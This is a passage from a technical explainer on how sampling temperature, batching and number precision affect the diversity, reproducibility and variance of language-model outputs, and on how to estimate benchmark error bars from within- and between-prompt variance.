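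Post-training alone can't explain Qwen's repetitiveness in the word-association study, because all three models had been post-trained. Rodriguez and colleagues point to Qwen's size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) offers some support, since larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones from the same family. But Qwen also had a different developer and different training data from Llama and Mistral, so three models aren't enough to isolate the effect of size.

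### Getting more variety

Raising the temperature can make responses more varied, but it can also make some of them unusable. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Phi-3-mini, answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of various groups, such as Germans or conservatives. They took 500 samples per question and compared the answers with those of real respondents. They also tested OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3-mini, each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group.

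| T | Phi-3: distance from human answers | Phi-3: variance | OpinionGPT: distance from human answers | OpinionGPT: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.235 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.073 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.213 | 0.078 | 0.192 | 0.112 |

Phi-3 and OpinionGPT both came closer to the human answers as T rose, but the rate of invalid answers (ones matching none of the options) increased markedly, especially for OpinionGPT. Williams and colleagues chose T = 0.9 as a compromise. Even at that temperature, there were between 6 and 17 questions, depending on the group, for which Phi-3 gave the same answer in every valid sample.

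France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, found a similarly narrow useful range when they asked models for impressions of American cities. In early tests, OpenAI's models gave almost the same responses every time below T = 1. From about T = 1.6, some responses began normally and then drifted into odd symbols or fragments of other languages. In their regression for T between 1 and 1.8, the number of different words in a set of 173 responses rose by about 350 per unit of T. Asking the models to be creative and consider different aspects of the city had about the same effect as raising T by one unit.

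Another way to get variety is to change the text in the model's context. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, controlled the language of a reasoning model's thoughts. They began the thoughts with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language, then had the model give its final response in English. They sampled 15 responses to each of 100 open-ended questions and measured the Distinct Score.

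At T = 0.6, Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 different responses out of 15 (28.6%) when it thought in English. Thinking in Hebrew raised this share to 41.3%, and using each of 15 languages once raised it to 43.7%, or about 6.6 different responses. Quality, which another model graded out of 100, fell from 96.8 in English to an average of 95.8 in the other languages. Mixing languages at T = 1 gave about as much diversity as using English alone at T = 2.

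Temperature only reweights next tokens that already have some probability, whereas changing the language the model reasons in changes the logits themselves. The 15 mixed-language responses therefore come from different distributions, even though the user's question stays the same. Part of their variety comes from differences between the 15 starting texts, much as it would if the prompts were different.

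### Why responses differ even at T = 0

Renze and Guven recommended T = 0 for problem solving, partly because it makes results as reproducible as possible. Responses can still vary at T = 0, as the 80 different responses about Richard Feynman showed. This happens because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves the total at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

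According to Thinking Machines, a language model's responses to one prompt can differ between runs even at temperature 0 because the batch size changes. It rejects the common explanation that a chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how nearly tied two tokens must be for batching to change which one a model chooses. They had a small Qwen model make 32,640 next-token choices, first processing each text alone and then in batches of 32. Only 62 choices changed, and in every case the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart.

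The number format makes a large difference. In a separate test, 320 choices (about 1%) changed with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 45 changed with the more precise float16, and none changed with 32-bit numbers. If each token independently had a 1% chance of changing, 63% of 100-token responses would contain at least one change. The effect of batching also depends on the length of the text in ways that are hard to predict. Batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, so a test of only that length would miss the problem.

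Changes like these can noticeably affect benchmark scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at T = 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was, in percentage points:

| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
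| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two, which vary most, are reasoning models. A deviation of 9.15 points is nearly three problems out of 30. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's deviation was only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its responses diverged somewhere. Most of those changes evidently cancelled out or didn't affect the score much.

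Above T = 0, Yuan and colleagues again saw scores vary between set-ups, but the pattern was less clear. With 64 samples per AIME problem, the first model's scores varied more with 32-bit numbers (0.74 points) than with bfloat16 (0.37). Once rounding changes a token, the rest of the response is effectively a new random draw, so these differences are hard to tell apart from sampling noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that rounding also shifts the token probabilities themselves, which could affect performance at any temperature.

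The most direct fix is to rewrite the server's low-level routines so that batch size no longer affects the responses, but this slows the server down. In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version. The slowdown can be much larger under other conditions. *CoRun* (2026) reports throughput losses of up to 74%, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%.

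*CoRun* and *LLM-42* both propose methods with lower overhead. *CoRun* pads batches to fixed shapes, because most of the fast routines give a request the same result at any position in a batch of the same shape. *LLM-42* generates tokens the fast way and then checks them against a repeatable calculation. Yuan and colleagues store the model's weights as 16-bit numbers but calculate with 32-bit ones. This takes 34% less memory than using 32 bits throughout, and it kept divergence below 3.4%.

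Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model instead of the server, training small models to leave a wider gap between the top two logits. The share of responses that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Fixing the arithmetic isn't always enough, either. *Vosti* (2026) points out that a server may also split up a prompt differently or reuse stored calculations from earlier requests, so every part of the system has to behave consistently.

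Repeatable arithmetic also makes it possible to reproduce responses above T = 0. The version of SGLang that LMSYS describes lets users set a seed, a number that determines all the random draws for a request. The same prompt, temperature and seed then give the same response. A different seed can still give a different response, so fixing the seed doesn't reduce the within-prompt variance.

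## How temperature changes the mean and variance of quality

Responses can differ in almost every word and still get the same reward. Asked for 17 × 23, a model might explain its working in a hundred different ways that all end in 391. Every response then scores 1, so the reward has no variance. The variance of the reward can also rise as the text becomes less varied. In the earlier story example, raising T from 1 to 2 made the responses less varied but increased refusals from 10% to 25% of responses. If a story scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, this raises the variance of the reward from 0.09 to 0.19.

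Changing the temperature moves probability from some responses to others, so its effect on quality depends on whether the responses that gain probability are better than the ones that lose it.

### When cooling raises the average reward

Whole-response tempering is the simpler case. It gives a response y the probability $\pi_\beta(y) = p(y)^\beta / Z$, where p(y) is the model's own probability for the response. Differentiating with respect to β gives

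$$\frac{d\pi_\beta(y)}{d\beta} = \pi_\beta(y)\,\big(\ln p(y) - \mathrm{E}[\ln p]\big)$$

As β rises and T falls, a response gains probability if its log-probability is above the current average, and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying both sides by the reward and adding up over all responses gives the rate at which the expected reward changes:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{E}[r]}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \ln p)$$

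Tomihari and Sato prove this identity and conclude that lowering the temperature raises the expected reward only where more probable responses tend to be better. The covariance depends on the probabilities at the current β, so its sign can change as the temperature falls. As the temperature approaches zero, only the most probable response remains, and the expected reward approaches that response's reward.

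In one test on 500 competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.8% right at T = 1, 68.3% at T = 0.25 and 71.4% with approximate whole-response tempering at β = 4. More likely responses were evidently better on average, but likelihood tracked quality only loosely. The responses at T = 0.25 had a higher average log-probability per token than those from whole-response tempering (−0.061 against −0.077) but were less accurate.

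The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, a post-trained model. It got 47.0% right with ordinary sampling, 47.2% at the lower temperature and 51.0% with whole-response tempering. One possible reason is that the covariance between likelihood and quality can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. If post-training has already made a model's responses similar in likelihood or quality, that covariance is small, and cooling can improve average quality only slightly.

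Tomihari and Sato also tried a model with random weights. Tempering made its responses more likely, but accuracy stayed at zero. This follows from the identity, because a reward that never varies has zero covariance with log-probability. In another test, they created rewards by mixing each response's log-probability with a near-random number computed from its text. The gain from tempering grew roughly linearly with the covariance. Because they built the rewards partly from log-probability, this result illustrates the identity more than it tests it.

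### The token-by-token version

Ordinary temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every step, so the total log-probability of the response is no longer the right quantity. Taking the logarithm of the token-by-token formula and differentiating with respect to β gives a sum over the tokens instead:

$$S(y) = \sum_t \big(\ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \mu_t\big), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{E}[r]}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}(r, S)$$

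Here $\mu_t$ is the mean log-probability of the candidate tokens at step t, weighted by their probabilities at the current temperature. S therefore measures how much more likely the chosen tokens were than a typical draw at the same step. A token chosen from 1,000 equally likely options adds nothing to S, although it adds −6.9 to the log-probability of the response.

The two covariances can have opposite signs, which explains why lowering the temperature in the story example led to more refusals under whole-response tempering and fewer under token-by-token sampling. With a reward of 1 for any story and 0 for the refusal, the covariance with ln p at T = 1 is −0.42, because each story is much less likely than the refusal. The covariance with S is +0.20, because a story's first token is more likely than the refusal's and the choice among the 1,000 endings adds nothing to S.

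Multiplying either result by −1/T² gives the derivative with respect to T, so a positive covariance means the expected reward falls as the temperature rises.

### The variance of the reward

The same derivation gives the rate of change for the average of any score, including the squared reward. Write m for the expected reward. The variance is E[r²] − m², so under whole-response tempering its rate of change is

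$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}(r^2, \ln p) - 2m\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, \ln p) = \mathrm{Cov}\big((r-m)^2, \ln p\big)$$

The last step adds the constant m² inside the covariance, which doesn't change the covariance. For token-by-token sampling, S replaces ln p. In both cases, lowering the temperature reduces the variance if responses with unusually high or low rewards are less likely.

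Temperature can change the variance of quality without changing the mean. Suppose a model has three possible condolence letters. At T = 1, it writes a competent letter that scores 5 with probability 0.6, a moving one that scores 8 with probability 0.2, and a clumsy one that scores 2 with probability 0.2. The moving and clumsy letters are equally likely at every temperature, so the mean score is always 5. The variance is 1.6 at T = 0.5, 3.6 at T = 1 and 4.8 at T = 2. A comparison of mean scores alone would miss this effect.

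Rewards of 0 or 1 don't allow this kind of separation for a single prompt. If P is the success rate at temperature T, the variance is P(1 − P), and the squared distance from the mean is (1 − P)² for a correct response and P² for a wrong one. The difference between those two is 1 − 2P, so the identity simplifies to

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}{dT} = (1 - 2P)\,\frac{dP}{dT}$$

The variance increases with the success rate P until P reaches one half, then decreases as P rises further. At T = 0, with repeatable arithmetic, the model gives the same response every time, so P is 0 or 1 and the variance is zero. At very high temperatures nearly every response fails, so the variance in quality is again almost zero, even though the text itself is at its most varied.

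### Measured success rates

Studying what happens between these extremes takes many responses to the same question at many temperatures. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) collected these in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, with the eventual aim of choosing temperatures for repeated attempts. They tested four open models: GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 7B Instruct, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Each model answered programming problems checked by unit tests (LiveCodeBench), competition maths problems (MATH-500) and multiple-choice questions about what one character believes another character believes (Hi-ToM). For each question, they typically drew 1,500 responses at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from as low as 0.075 to as high as 4.2. Qwen3-8B alone generated more than 100 million responses to the programming problems.

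Nearly all the questions had one of two profiles. In the first, the model always succeeds at T = 0 and its success rate falls steadily as T rises. In the second, the model always fails at T = 0, does best at some positive temperature and then declines. For many questions with the second profile, the success rate peaks just above T = 0. These questions are usually easy, but greedy decoding happens to make a mistake that a little randomness is enough to avoid.

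Orly and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each question's results with a procedure that allows only one peak, so the fitted curves would look single-peaked whatever the data were like. The evidence that profiles have a single peak is their report that very few questions deviated from the pattern, and that most of those deviations were too small to distinguish from chance. They also left out questions that the model solved less than 0.1% of the time at its best temperature, and on Hi-ToM they kept only those with a success rate below 30% in a first round.

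The best temperature varied considerably with the model and the task. Orly and colleagues left out questions whose best temperature was at or near 0, then plotted a moving average of the best temperature from the easiest questions to the hardest. On MATH-500, the average rose from 0.74 to 0.90 for GPT-OSS and from 0.49 to 0.70 for Mistral, but fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. On Hi-ToM, it rose for all four models. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 1.89 to 3.19, a range in which many models write nonsense.

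Harder questions also tended to have a narrower range of useful temperatures, meaning temperatures at which the success rate was at least half its peak. The trend was in this direction for every model on every benchmark, but its strength varied a great deal. On MATH-500, difficulty accounted for 77% of the variation in the width of this range for Qwen3-8B but only 2% for Mistral.

### What the profiles mean for variance

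A toy calculation with three invented questions shows how each profile turns into a variance curve. Suppose a single token decides whether the response is right. As in the earlier example of the unreliable tail, 50,000 tokens make no sense at that point, and each has a logit 15 below the top token's. The other candidates are as follows:

- **Question A:** the right token is on top, and one plausible wrong token trails it by 3.
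- **Question B:** a wrong token is on top, and the only right one trails it by 1.
- **Question C:** a wrong token is on top, and eight right ones each trail it by 1, perhaps because eight different methods would work.

For question B, the success rate is

$$P(T) = \frac{e^{-1/T}}{1 + e^{-1/T} + 50{,}000\,e^{-15/T}}$$

and the other two formulas follow the same pattern.

| T | A: success rate | A: variance | B: success rate | B: variance | C: success rate | C: variance |
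|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Question A has the first profile. Its variance stays near zero until the model samples from the tail often enough to affect its answers, reaches the maximum of 0.25 at about T = 1.37, where the model is right half the time, and then falls. The variance is almost the same at T = 1.25 and T = 1.5, although the success rate drops from 72% to 29%, so the variance alone doesn't show which side of the peak a model is on.

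Questions B and C both have the second profile, but their variance curves differ. B's success rate never reaches one half, so its variance peaks at the same temperature as its success rate, about 1.1. C's success rate crosses one half twice, near T = 0.5 as it rises and near T = 1.55 as it falls, so its variance has two peaks of 0.25. Between them, the variance dips to 0.19 where the success rate is highest.

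The published results also give the average variance over real questions. Orly and colleagues list, for each temperature, the chance of success in one attempt, which is P, and the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − P)². Subtracting the first from the second leaves P(1 − P). On LiveCodeBench, this gives the following averages:

| T | GPT-OSS 20B: success rate | GPT-OSS 20B: variance | Mistral 7B: success rate | Mistral 7B: variance | Qwen3-8B: success rate | Qwen3-8B: variance |
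|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.080 | 0.178 | 0.020 | 0.585 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.389 | 0.132 | 0.181 | 0.057 | 0.580 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.402 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.068 | 0.573 | 0.070 |
| 1.5 | 0.214 | 0.109 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.563 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.100 |
| 2.5 | – | – | – | – | 0.326 | 0.136 |
| 3 | – | – | – | – | 0.113 | 0.082 |

The success rates are higher than ordinary benchmark scores because they leave out the questions a model almost never solves.

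Between T = 0.1 and T = 1, Qwen3-8B's average success rate hardly changed, but its average variance more than doubled. At higher temperatures, the model sometimes failed questions it had always got right at low temperatures and sometimes solved questions it had always got wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled in the average. This may also be why Renze and Guven saw no significant change in average accuracy between T = 0 and T = 1, although the average would also stay flat if no question's success rate changed.

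The variance peaked at about T = 1 for GPT-OSS and Mistral, but not until about T = 2.5 for Qwen3-8B. At that temperature, Qwen's success rate had dropped by nearly half. High within-prompt variance can occur because a model is producing useful alternatives or because more of its responses are starting to fail.

### A few tokens decide the score

Most of the tokens in a response have little effect on whether it is right. The token-by-token identity shows why this matters for temperature. Write $Q_t(v)$ for the expected reward if the token at step t is v and the model samples the rest of the response at the current temperature. The covariance with S then splits into one term for each step:

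$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{E}[r]}{d\beta} = \sum_t \mathrm{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_v\big(Q_t(v),\, \ln p(v \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance in each term is taken over the candidate tokens v. A step contributes only if its candidates lead to different expected rewards. A choice between "so" and "therefore" contributes almost nothing, even if the two words are equally likely. A choice between 20 and 30 in the middle of a calculation can matter much more because it can change the final answer.

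*Control the Temperature* traces the loss of accuracy at high temperatures to such sensitive positions. Its measure, sampling risk, is the reward from finishing a partly written response greedily, minus the average reward from sampling only the next token and then finishing greedily. The researchers measured this risk in 100 maths answers that Llama-3.1-8B had got right with greedy decoding, wherever the most likely next token was a whole number. In one word problem, the model had to state the price of a pair of football boots. The greedy token, 20, led to the correct total of 115, and the alternative, 30, led to 105.

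If a solution has ten positions where a wrong token makes it fail, and the chance of a wrong token is 1% at each, the success rate is 90%. At 5% it is 60%, and at 20% it is only 11%. The variances are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.10, so a steady increase in the error rate per token can make the variance rise and then fall.

The paper's remedy is selective sampling. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether a position is risky. At risky positions the program takes the most likely token, and elsewhere it samples at the chosen temperature with min-p. To create the classifier's training data, the researchers tried several of the most likely next tokens at each position of a correct greedy answer and checked which still led to the right result.

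They compared methods by a combined score for accuracy and diversity over a range of temperatures, counting diversity only among correct responses. Selective sampling scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.30 on three sets of maths problems, against 0.38, 0.40 and 0.25 for min-p alone. The advantage was small at T = 0.5 and below and grew at higher temperatures. An existing method that adjusts the temperature according to next-token entropy scored 0.35, 0.36 and 0.24. High-risk positions tended to have high entropy, but entropy is also high where many phrasings would do equally well, so it does not reliably identify where sampling is risky.

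This is good evidence that some positions matter much more than others, but weaker evidence that they explain the whole loss of accuracy, because the initial analysis covered only numbers and the experiments used one model, mostly on maths. Sampling risk in this set-up also misses cases where sampling helps, because the classifier was trained only on correct greedy answers, where sampling a token can only do harm or make no difference. For questions with Orly and colleagues' second profile, greedy decoding fails, so the model must choose a token other than the greedy one somewhere to answer correctly.

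### When sharpening makes answers worse

When someone samples several responses and takes the most common answer, lowering the temperature can also make the final answer worse, even if it raises the probability that each response is correct. This is because the final answer is correct only if the right answer appears more often than any single wrong answer.

Suppose a model can reach the correct answer in two ways, each with probability 0.2. One wrong answer has a single route with probability 0.3, and 30 other wrong answers have probability 0.01 each. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the most likely wrong answer, so a large enough vote selects it. Whole-response tempering with β = 2 squares the probability of each route and rescales the results. The 30 unlikely answers nearly vanish, and the correct answer rises to 0.46, but the most likely wrong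 answer rises to 0.52, so the vote selects that instead. At β = 4, the probability of a correct response falls to 0.28, because the covariance between reward and log-probability has become negative by then.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found the same pattern in real models. In the case they examine most closely, sharpening with β = 4 raised the average probability of a correct response from 0.433 to 0.464. The correct answer's average margin over its strongest rival went from +0.132 to −0.072. They sampled eight responses per problem at T = 1 and compared an ordinary vote with one that weighted each response by its probability cubed, which imitates whole-response tempering with β = 4. For code, where no two programs need match, they used a measure of similarity to find the consensus. The table shows the scores in per cent before and after weighting:

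| Benchmark | Nemotron-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (code) | 24.4 → 22.5 | 36.6 → 38.3 | 33.4 → 34.8 |
| LiveAoPSBench (maths) | 34.1 → 15.7 | 64.7 → 62.9 | 50.2 → 46.4 |
| PHYSICS | 23.9 → 16.9 | 72.9 → 71.0 | 43.2 → 39.3 |

Scores fell in seven of the nine cases. The largest drop, 18.5 points, left Nemotron below the 21.5% it got by using the first response. That result is hard to explain by a lost majority, and it suggests that Nemotron's likelier responses were worse on these problems. Length may have contributed, because every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so sharpening tends to favour short responses.

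The same β can also have very different effects on different prompts. With β = 4, a response whose log-probability is higher by 1 gets about 20 times the weight. If the gap is 10, it gets about 10 trillion times the weight, and the vote is effectively over. For β close to 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sharpened and the original distribution is approximately

$$\frac{(\beta - 1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln p)$$

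so prompts whose responses vary more in log-probability change more.

Yang and colleagues propose ranking the eight responses by likelihood and weighting each by its rank, with weights that stop increasing near the top. This limits the influence of any one response and treats all prompts alike. Compared with the ordinary vote, the weights improved the score in five cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by at most 1.0 point in the others.

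## Separating differences between prompts from sampling noise

A few responses give only a rough estimate of a prompt's expected reward. If five responses to one prompt average 0.6 and five responses to another average 0.4, the second prompt may be harder, or its responses may have scored lower by chance. Over many prompts, this sampling noise makes the prompts look more different from one another than they are, so a calculation that ignores it overstates the between-prompt variance.

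Later work on language models builds on the approach in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), although the statistics are much older. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an infinite pool of similar questions. The score on each question is its expected score plus a random deviation that changes with every response. A benchmark score is therefore uncertain both because other questions could have been drawn and because the model could have answered the same questions differently.

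### Estimating the two components

Suppose a model gives K responses to each of N prompts. The estimate takes five steps:

1. For each prompt, average the K rewards.
2. For each prompt, add up the squared differences between the rewards and that average, and divide by K − 1.
3. Average the results of step 2 over all the prompts. This estimates the average within-prompt variance.
4. Calculate the variance of the N averages from step 1.
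5. Subtract the within-prompt variance divided by K. What remains estimates the between-prompt variance.

Step 2 divides by K − 1 because the sampled rewards lie closer to their own average than to the true expected reward. Dividing by K would make the estimate too low on average.

Step 5 is the small-K correction, and it follows from the law of total variance. Write $\bar r$ for the average of the K rewards for one prompt. Its expected value is the prompt's expected reward. The K draws are independent, so for a fixed prompt the variance of their average is the within-prompt variance divided by K. Adding the two parts gives

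$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) = V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}$$

Suppose the true between-prompt variance is 0.02, the within-prompt variance is 0.20 and K is 5. The variance of the prompt averages is then 0.02 + 0.20/5 = 0.06, three times the true value. Adding prompts doesn't remove this bias, because the estimate still converges to 0.06. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces it, but slowly. At K = 20 the variance of the averages is still 0.03, which is 50% too large.

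The earlier example of the tides and the limerick assumed that the four responses to each prompt were the only possible ones. If they are samples instead, step 2 gives variances of 2.67 and 6.67, which average 4.67. The prompt averages, 6 and 4, have a variance of 2 (dividing by N − 1, which matters with only two prompts). Subtracting 4.67/4 leaves a between-prompt variance of 0.83, so the between-prompt share falls from 22% to 15%. The corrected estimate can be negative if the prompt averages are closer together than sampling noise alone would usually make them. In that case, there is no detectable difference between the prompts.

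Many software variance functions divide by K by default. Wang's code uses one of these, so it subtracts the average variance divided by K − 1 instead of K, which gives the same result. Mixing the two conventions introduces a small error. Neither version works with K = 1, because a single response per prompt contains no information about the spread within the prompt.

Statisticians call this kind of calculation a random-effects analysis of variance, and *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to changes in a prompt, shows that the two are equivalent. The between-prompt share has a useful interpretation in that tradition. It is the reliability of a single response, meaning the fraction of the variance in single scores that reflects real differences between prompts. For the average of K responses, the reliability is

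$$\rho_K = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/K}$$

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare configurations of an AI system, but it works the same way for prompts. With a variance of 0.02 between prompts and 0.20 between responses to the same prompt, the reliability is 9% for one response per prompt and 33% for five. Reaching 80% takes 40 responses per prompt.

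Real shares are often higher than in this example. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured them for agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Across models, the share ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a set of reasoning and retrieval tasks, and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of agent tasks. By the formula above, 80% reliability on GAIA would take ten runs per task at the low end of that range and two at the high end.

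The between-prompt share also depends on the choice of prompts. Adding very easy prompts to a set of hard ones raises it, even though the model is no more consistent on any prompt. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks would similarly count differences between task averages as differences between configurations, pushing the pooled share above the share for any single task.

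### Why temperature moves variance from one part to the other

For rewards of 0 or 1, the total variance is m(1 − m), as the first section explained, where m is the overall fraction of correct responses. With p as the success rate on one prompt, the two components are

$$V_{\text{within}} = m - \mathrm{E}[p^2], \qquad V_{\text{between}} = \mathrm{E}[p^2] - m^2$$

The average of p² appears in both components with opposite signs, so if temperature changes that average but not m, one component increases by exactly as much as the other decreases.

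If a model solves each of ten questions half the time, the total variance is 0.25, all of it within prompts. If the model always solves five of the questions and never solves the other five, the total variance is again 0.25, but all of it is between prompts. Someone with only one response per question would see about five correct answers in both cases and couldn't distinguish them.

Miller uses a more realistic case to show what cooling does. A model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its success rates at T = 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At T = 0, it gets every question right where that rate was above one half and every other question wrong. Applying the temperature formula at two more temperatures gives:

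| T | Between-prompt variance | Within-prompt variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.215 | 0.250 |

The overall score is 50% throughout. Cooling removes the randomness from each answer, but it triples the between-prompt variance.

When rewards are real numbers, the total variance can change even if the mean does not. In the condolence letter example, the mean stayed at 5 while the variance for a single prompt tripled between T = 0.5 and T = 2.

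### What more responses per prompt can do

The standard error of a benchmark score is its typical distance from the score the model would get on an endless supply of such questions. It depends on the two components in different ways:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/K}{N}}$$

With 100 questions like those in Miller's case, the standard error at T = 1 is 5.0 percentage points for one response per question, 4.1 for two and 3.5 for four. More responses can't bring it below 2.9, because they don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. At T = 0 it is 5.0 however many responses the model gives to each question, since they are all the same.

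If new questions are at least as easy to get as new responses, it is better to add questions. The within-prompt part of the error depends only on the total number of responses, N × K, while the between-prompt part shrinks only as N grows. With 600 responses, the standard error is 2.0 points for 600 questions answered once each and 3.3 points for 100 questions answered six times each. In practice, good questions are usually harder to get than more responses.

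Miller warns against treating the N × K responses as independent observations. In this example, with 100 questions and ten responses to each, doing so would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the correct 3.2. The same problem arises when questions share source material. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error for one of Anthropic's models, from 0.44 to 1.34.

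If the answer is a single token, removing the within-prompt part doesn't require resampling. The model's probability for the correct token is the expected reward, and Miller recommends using it directly. This doesn't work when a model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final token depends on the reasoning, which varies between samples.

When a benchmark has few problems, its standard error can stay large however many responses are sampled. One of Wang's results pages, *model aime2025 cot*, covers the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, with about 1,100 responses per problem from many of the models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 26.6% right. For a single pass through the problems, the standard error is 8.1 points, which combines 6.8 from the choice of problems and 4.3 from sampling (the squares add up). Averaging over all the responses removes almost all of the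 sampling error but doesn't reduce the 6.8 points from the choice of problems.

Even 6.8 may give a false sense of precision. The usual error bars assume that an average over many questions follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this assumption works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but makes the error bars too narrow for those with fewer than a few hundred.

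The between-prompt part doesn't always count. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Someone who wants to know how a model does on exactly those questions can ignore the others that might have come up, which leaves only the sampling noise. For most benchmarks, people care about the ability the questions test, so they need both parts.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

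When two models answer the same questions, the choice of questions affects both scores. A set that happens to be easy raises both, and much of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference in reward on each question and then the variance of those differences. For models A and B, with expected rewards $x_A$ and $x_B$ on a question, the variance is

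$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(x_A - x_B) + V_{\text{within},A} + V_{\text{within},B}$$

The first term is small if the same questions are hard for both models. The other two don't cancel, because the two models' responses to a question are sampled independently. Pairing therefore reduces the between-prompt noise, and averaging over K responses reduces the within-prompt noise.

Wang works out the combined effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with two typical models that each solve about half of them:

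| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one response | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold by a third. Using both lowers it by two thirds or more, because each removes variation that the other leaves.

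Miller's formula for planning an experiment shows how much depends on K. It gives the smallest true difference that a test with N questions would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

$$\delta = 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_A - x_B) + V_{\text{within},A}/K + V_{\text{within},B}/K}{N}}$$

Miller's example has 198 questions, a within-prompt variance of 1/6 for each model, and a first term of 1/9. Sampling ten responses per question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to about 7.5 points. Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates, but that correlation gives 1/12. With 1/12, the detectable differences are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so averaging helps slightly more than in the published example.

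Many published rankings are based on gaps too small for these tests to distinguish from noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### Noise across many benchmarks

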